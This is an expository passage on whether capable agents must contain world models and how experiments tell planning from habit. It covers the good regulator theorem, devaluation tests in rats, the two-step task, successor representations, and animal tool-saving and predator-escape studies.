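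For an agent, such a mapping is a policy that doesn't randomise. The main objection, made in the blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021), is that this kind of "model" cannot predict the next state for an arbitrary state and action. A thermostat may turn the heating up in cold weather without representing what would happen if it turned the heating down. Richens and colleagues note that the mapping can even be constant. If one setting kept the room at the same temperature in all weather, a heater fixed at that setting would count as a model of the weather.

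Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, although these are unnecessarily complex. The "every" in their title is therefore an overstatement. John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that their paper might have the "most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics.

The newer theorem proves more because it uses many goals. A regulator's responses show only how it pursues its one task. An agent that accepts any goal has to respond differently to goals that differ only in the number k, and one can infer what its actions lead to from those differences.

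### Containing a model and using it

A lookup table could also meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem. A corridor table could have an entry for every history and every goal up to some depth, filled with the choices of a planner. The researcher would get the same choices from the table as from the planner and so recover the same probabilities. In this sense, containing a world model is a property of the agent function.

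The theorem supports the view that planners and sufficiently capable policies hold the same information. Planning uses a model and a goal to work out what to do, and the theorem shows that, in reverse, what an agent does for many different goals determines the model. A designer who wants a reactive agent to be good at enough goals therefore can't avoid giving it the information in a world model.

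But two programs can hold the same information and use it very differently. The number 5,183 determines its prime factors, 71 and 73, yet someone can write the number down without working them out. Similarly, the table determines the probability of slipping on square 3, but it doesn't store that probability or calculate with it.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows. To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to examine the agent's internals. Taufeeque and colleagues did this with a Sokoban network and found connections that encode where a push would leave a box.

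Richens and colleagues go further and write that there is no model-free path to general agents. If they mean that a general agent must end up with the information in a world model, this follows from the theorem, under its assumptions. It doesn't follow that designers have to build a model or train an agent to predict. The Sokoban network learned its partial model through model-free training, and the theorem gives some reason to expect this to happen more often as agents become more general. Richens and colleagues also give good engineering reasons for building an explicit model, such as learning from less data and making an agent easier to inspect, but these don't depend on the theorem.

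Part of the difficulty is the term "world model", whose meaning "remains surprisingly ambiguous", as Zhu complains in a 2026 introduction to the subject. People apply it to programs that predict the effects of actions, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Some even say that a policy implicitly contains one. Zhu's own definition is also broad, covering any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Richens and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires predictions of the next state and excludes a mere record of the present state.

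Brooks's view is therefore partly compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Brooks objected to explicit representations that one part of a robot passes to another, and an agent could satisfy the theorem without any. His robots also had a limited repertoire and never had to accept arbitrary goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But the theorem does count against extending his view to claim that an agent could pursue almost any goal in its environment without information about what its actions lead to.

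## Whether behaviour alone can reveal planning

Richens and colleagues proved that one can infer from a capable agent's choices what its actions lead to, but they did not show that the agent uses this information to plan. Psychologists have a similar problem with rats, which can't explain their choices, and with people, whose explanations may be wrong. They usually address it by changing one fact about a task and seeing whether the subject adjusts before it has had a chance to learn a new response.

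### Making the food unpleasant

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the classic test of this kind, *outcome devaluation*, with rats in the early 1980s. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unpleasant away from the lever, for example by giving the animal a drug that causes nausea after it eats. Finally, the animal can press the lever again, but doing so no longer delivers food.

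If the animal has stored a single value of 1 for pressing the lever, it should keep pressing, because nothing has happened at the lever to change that value. If it has instead stored the fact that pressing produces this food, and the food is now worth 0 to it, pressing is also worth 0 and the animal should stop. The experimenter withholds the food during the test because otherwise the animal could learn by trial and error that pressing has become unpleasant, which would make even a pure habit fade.

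*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a stricter version in which two levers deliver different foods and only one food becomes unpleasant. A general loss of appetite would reduce pressing on both levers. If the animal avoids only the lever for the spoiled food, it must have stored which lever produces which food.

Experiments differ on whether animals work less for a food that has lost its value. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats that had eaten their fill of one food then pressed the lever for it less than the lever for another food, regardless of their past exposure to cocaine. In *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse*, mice of one inbred strain ate fewer of the pellets that had made them ill, but pressed the lever for them as often as mice whose food had not lost its value.

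Akam and colleagues report that animals typically respond to devaluation early in training and may stop doing so after extensive practice. This fits the idea that planning gives way to habit, but the pattern isn't universal. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats whose lever pressing was insensitive to devaluation from the start. The result can also depend on which behaviour the experimenter measures. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, animals with devalued food visited the food tray at about half their usual rate during the unrewarded test, while the others visited it at 1.4 times their usual rate. This difference appeared in both drug groups, which was not true of lever pressing.

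An animal that stops pressing the lever has used a prediction about what pressing it produces. Planning usually involves more than this, because the prediction covers only one step and the animal may have stored it.

### A rare transition followed by a reward

Devaluation works only once per food, and researchers wanted a test they could repeat over hundreds of choices. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the *two-step task* for this in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, and many others have since adopted it. A person chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise. For B, these probabilities are reversed. In either state the person makes another choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

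The informative trials are those in which an option leads to the unusual state. Suppose both states seem worth 0.5, and someone chooses A, lands in *b* by chance and wins. A *model-free* learner, which simply repeats what has paid off, now favours A. A *model-based* learner uses its knowledge of where each option leads. If the win raises the value of *b* to 0.75, the options are worth

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

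B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

so it switches to B, although it has just won after choosing A.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual state, win | repeat | repeat |
| Unusual state, win | repeat | switch |
| Usual state, no win | switch | switch |
| Unusual state, no win | switch | repeat |

The 17 people in the experiment, who each had 201 trials, used both model-free and model-based learning. They were more likely to repeat an option after winning, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the option had led to its usual state. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that runs both kinds of learner and takes a weighted average of the values they assign to the options. The median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones. Ten of the 17 people showed the model-based effect, and seven of those ten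 also showed the model-free effect.

Brain scans did not separate planning from habit either. Daw and colleagues expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with learning from reward, to follow only the model-free values. It followed a mixture of model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched each person's choices. This makes it less likely that the brain contains a separate habit learner whose output one could observe on its own.

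Later experiments have repeatedly found the mixed pattern. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* cites many human studies in which a combined model explained choices better than either learner alone, and *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* found it in people with alcohol use disorder. The pattern is therefore reliable, but it could still have more than one cause.

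### Habits that imitate planning

In the original task, planning has no advantage over model-free learning. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the model-based learner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that model-based planning did not improve accuracy. People who know the rules seem to plan anyway, but animals often use an easier strategy, such as always choosing the same option.

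Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simplified task in which planning gave a larger advantage. Each option led to its usual state 80% of the time. One state gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The model-based learner now earned a reward 64.9% of the time and the model-free learner 59.4%. However, the clearer pattern of rewards made planning easier to imitate.

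Even the ordinary model-free learner appeared to take account of transitions. When it already strongly favoured the better option, it was likely both to repeat that option and to win in the state that option usually led to, so the two were correlated. Akam and colleagues confirmed that this false appearance goes away when the analysis also records whether each choice was correct.

They then built a learner that treats the last result as a cue. After enough practice, it follows four rules: choose A after a win in *a* or a loss in *b*, and choose B after a win in *b* or a loss in *a*. If it chooses A, lands in *b* and wins, it switches to B, as a planner would. But it never predicts where A or B will lead. An experimenter can detect this learner by looking at trials before the last one, which affect a model-based learner's choices but not this learner's.

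A more sophisticated learner keeps a running estimate of which state currently pays better. If it starts undecided and wins in *b*, the probability that *b* is better rises to

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

and a second win in *b* raises it to about 0.94, ignoring the small chance that the states have swapped. It then usually chooses B by a fixed rule. This resembles Russell and Norvig's model-based reflex agent. The learner won about as often as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to ten sessions of 10,000 trials, but people in these experiments typically complete about 200 trials.

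Akam and colleagues do not think such shortcuts explain most of the human results, because the participants knew the structure of the task and had little time to discover the shortcuts. They suggest that shortcuts might explain why, after long practice, a distracting second task no longer disrupts people's apparently model-based choices. Those people may have begun by planning and gradually turned their plans into rules.

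A network can also learn the pattern without anyone designing the shortcut. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one trial to the next in its activity. After its connections were fixed, the network still adapted to new rewards and showed the model-based pattern. Nobody had built a planner into it, and an observer could not tell from its choices alone whether it had developed something like one.

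Experimenters can make imitation harder by occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used this version, in which the rule "after a win in *a*, choose A" fails. But an agent could still imitate planning by tracking which state gives more reward and where A usually leads, then looking up its choice in a table with one entry for each of the four combinations. This strategy is more complicated to learn, as Akam and colleagues note, so passing the test makes planning a more plausible explanation, but not the only one.

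The test can also miss planning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* asks whether some apparently model-free choices come from people who select whole sequences of actions. Someone who evaluates "A, then the left-hand picture" as a unit might repeat it after a win even if the transition was unusual. That person's choices would look habitual even though they came from comparing possible courses of action.

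### Storing where actions lead

Akam and colleagues compare their more sophisticated learner with the *successor representation*, a method that lies between stored habits and planning. An agent that uses it stores, for each state s, how often it expects to visit every other state s′, with later visits counting for less. It calculates the value of s from these numbers and the rewards R:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′), summed over s′

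M(s, s′) stores the expected number of visits to s′ from s. The agent needs only one multiplication and one addition per state, and doesn't have to simulate any path.

Suppose the left branch of a fork leads through a hall to room 1, which contains food, and the right branch leads through another hall to room 2, which is empty. An agent learns to go left. In one experiment, a researcher moves the food to room 2 and shows the agent the contents of both rooms, without letting it walk there from the fork. In another, the researcher leaves the food in room 1 but swaps the exits of the halls, then lets the agent explore from the halls onward. In both experiments, the agent should now turn right at the fork to reach the food.

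| Agent | Food moved | Exits swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Stores a value for each turn | left | left |
| Uses a successor representation | right | left |
| Plans with an updated model | right | right |

The successor agent adjusts to the moved food because it stores where each branch leads separately from what is there. After the exits are swapped, its predictions from the halls are correct, but at the fork it still predicts that the left branch ends in room 1. To correct this, it must walk from the fork again or replay the route internally, as a Dyna agent does. The planner combines "left leads to this hall" with "this hall now leads to room 2" and needs no further experience.

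A successor agent would therefore pass the devaluation test. It would also show essentially the same pattern as a planner in the original two-step task, where only the rewards change. To tell it apart from a planner, an experimenter has to change a transition that comes after the agent's choice.

### Apes, ravens and valuable tools

Some of the best-known claims about animal planning come from experiments that change neither the value of the outcome nor the transitions. Mulcahy and Call reported in 2006 that orangutans and bonobos save tools for later. The apes learned to get food from an apparatus with a tool. Then, with the apparatus out of reach, they chose between that tool and three useless objects, left the room, and returned an hour later, or 14 hours later in one experiment. Kabadayi and Osvath reported similar results with ravens in 2017. The useful object was either a stone that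 worked an apparatus or a bottle cap the ravens could exchange for food, and in some tests they passed up a small piece of food to take it.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a learner that never imagines the future. It stores a value v for each response to a stimulus and a value w for each stimulus. When behaviour B in the presence of stimulus S leads to stimulus S′, it updates both:

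Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here v is the value of doing B in the presence of S, w is the value of S, u′ is the inborn value of S′ (positive for food), w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate. Because w′ appears in both formulas, a stimulus that leads to food can itself become rewarding, as a click does for an animal that has often heard it before a treat.

Lind sets the learning rate α to 0.2 and the value of the large reward to 6. If we ignore a small cost of acting, one successful use of the tool raises the value of the apparatus from 0 to 1.2. On the next trial, taking the tool leads to the apparatus, which now has value, so the tool's value rises from 0 to 0.24. After enough trials, the tool's value approaches that of the food. The learner then takes the tool because the tool itself has become attractive, and may even choose it over a small reward worth 2.

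Across 500 simulated animals, the learner chose the useful objects well above chance and reproduced several differences between the experiments, such as the ravens doing better than the apes. The ravens had received more training, including experience with the useless objects. A simpler learner without the stimulus values failed and came to prefer the small reward.

Lind's simulations underestimated how well ravens did with the stone, and overestimated how well two apes did in a control experiment, where they brought back the right tool only 2 times in 16. Lind also had to assume what the animals had learned beforehand. The simulations show only that associative learning could have produced most of the results.

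Lind's main criticism of the experiments is nevertheless strong. Correct choices kept earning food in nearly all the tests, so the animals could learn during them. Testing without reward, as in devaluation experiments, would prevent this. Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as choosing with a view to a future the animal can't yet perceive, in a kind of task it has no inborn tendency to solve. Lind's learner meets that definition without simulating anything, so the definition doesn't single out agents that plan by comparing predicted futures.

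*Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans can keep an object and trade it for food later, but allows that they may have chosen the object because it had long been associated with reward. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* defends richer accounts by citing chicks that find their way around a barrier with no prior experience of such problems. This is good evidence that birds don't learn every solution by association, but it isn't clear evidence of planning, because the chicks may have inherited a suitable response. Lind also excludes food-hoarding birds such as jays from the associative explanation, because their abilities probably depend on inborn specialisations that the model leaves out.

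### Landscapes where planning pays

A test can also miss planning when the situation gives a planner no advantage. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated prey trying to reach safety on a 15 by 15 grid while being chased by a predator that was, on average, one and a half times as fast. The planning prey ran a Monte Carlo tree search before each move, simulating up to 5,000 states. That let it look about six moves ahead, although safety was at least 14 moves away. The habitual prey picked a complete route from a store of successful escapes and followed it to the end.

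Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by its entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of squares that obstacles occupy. Planning beat habit only when H was between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to obstacles on roughly 8% to 15% of the squares, or 18 to 33 of the 225. Below 0.3 and above 0.7, the difference in survival was not statistically significant. In the open, the best escape was nearly always along the edge, and in dense clutter there were few routes to choose from. With moderate clutter, the prey could hide behind obstacles or lure the predator to one side, and the right move depended on where the predator was. The prey also had to see far. When Mugan and MacIver limited its vision to five squares or fewer in such landscapes, planners did no better than habitual prey with unrestricted vision.

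The researchers compare the best landscapes for planning to savannas and suggest that the move from water to land 380 million years ago favoured the evolution of planning. MacIver explains in Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020) that an animal's movements there can hide it from an enemy or reveal it. The simulation makes the evolutionary claim plausible but doesn't test it directly, because it only tests which strategy survives on a grid.

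Mugan and MacIver's result also doesn't cover reactive agents in general. The habitual prey never changed course, even if the predator appeared in front of it. A trained policy that took the predator's position as input could react at every step without simulating anything, but they didn't test one. Their result shows that a prey animal in moderate clutter must respond to what the predator does, and that planning is one way to do so.

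Prey that can plan needn't do so all the time. In *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments*, Mugan and MacIver (2019) tested prey that followed stored routes in poorly connected areas and switched to planning when they entered well-connected ones. These prey relied on habit 75% to 85% of the time, yet their survival rate was only 9% lower than that of prey that always planned, and the difference was not statistically significant. An observer who watched such an animal only while it followed stored routes would not see it plan.

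### What a set of tests can rule out

A lookup table like the one in Block's conversation machine could reproduce an animal's responses to any finite set of tests, so no such set can rule out every reactive program. But an animal would have to acquire the table somehow, and researchers can often say what a particular kind of learner could have stored by the time of the test.

A learner that stores one value per action, and has never pressed a lever for spoiled food, can't respond to devaluation, so it can't explain an animal that does. This conclusion depends on both the learning rule and the animal's experience. Lind's results rule out a learner that stores only values for responses, but not one that also stores values for stimuli, and an inborn response could look the same as either. Researchers can record a Sokoban network's whole training, so they know far more about its history than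 about the history of a raven raised by people who played with it every day.

The most informative tests put a subject with a known history in a situation it has never met, change a transition several steps after its choice, and withhold reward while measuring the response. Each of these conditions rules out more learners that don't plan, or at least requires them to have stored more in advance. Better performance with more thinking time shows only that further computation helps.

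Recording an animal's brain activity can help when its behaviour doesn't show whether it is planning, as Akam and colleagues suggest. Mugan and MacIver cite an experiment in which Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region that represents place, while rats paused at a junction in a maze. While a rat stood still, the location represented in its hippocampus moved ahead of it along the possible paths.
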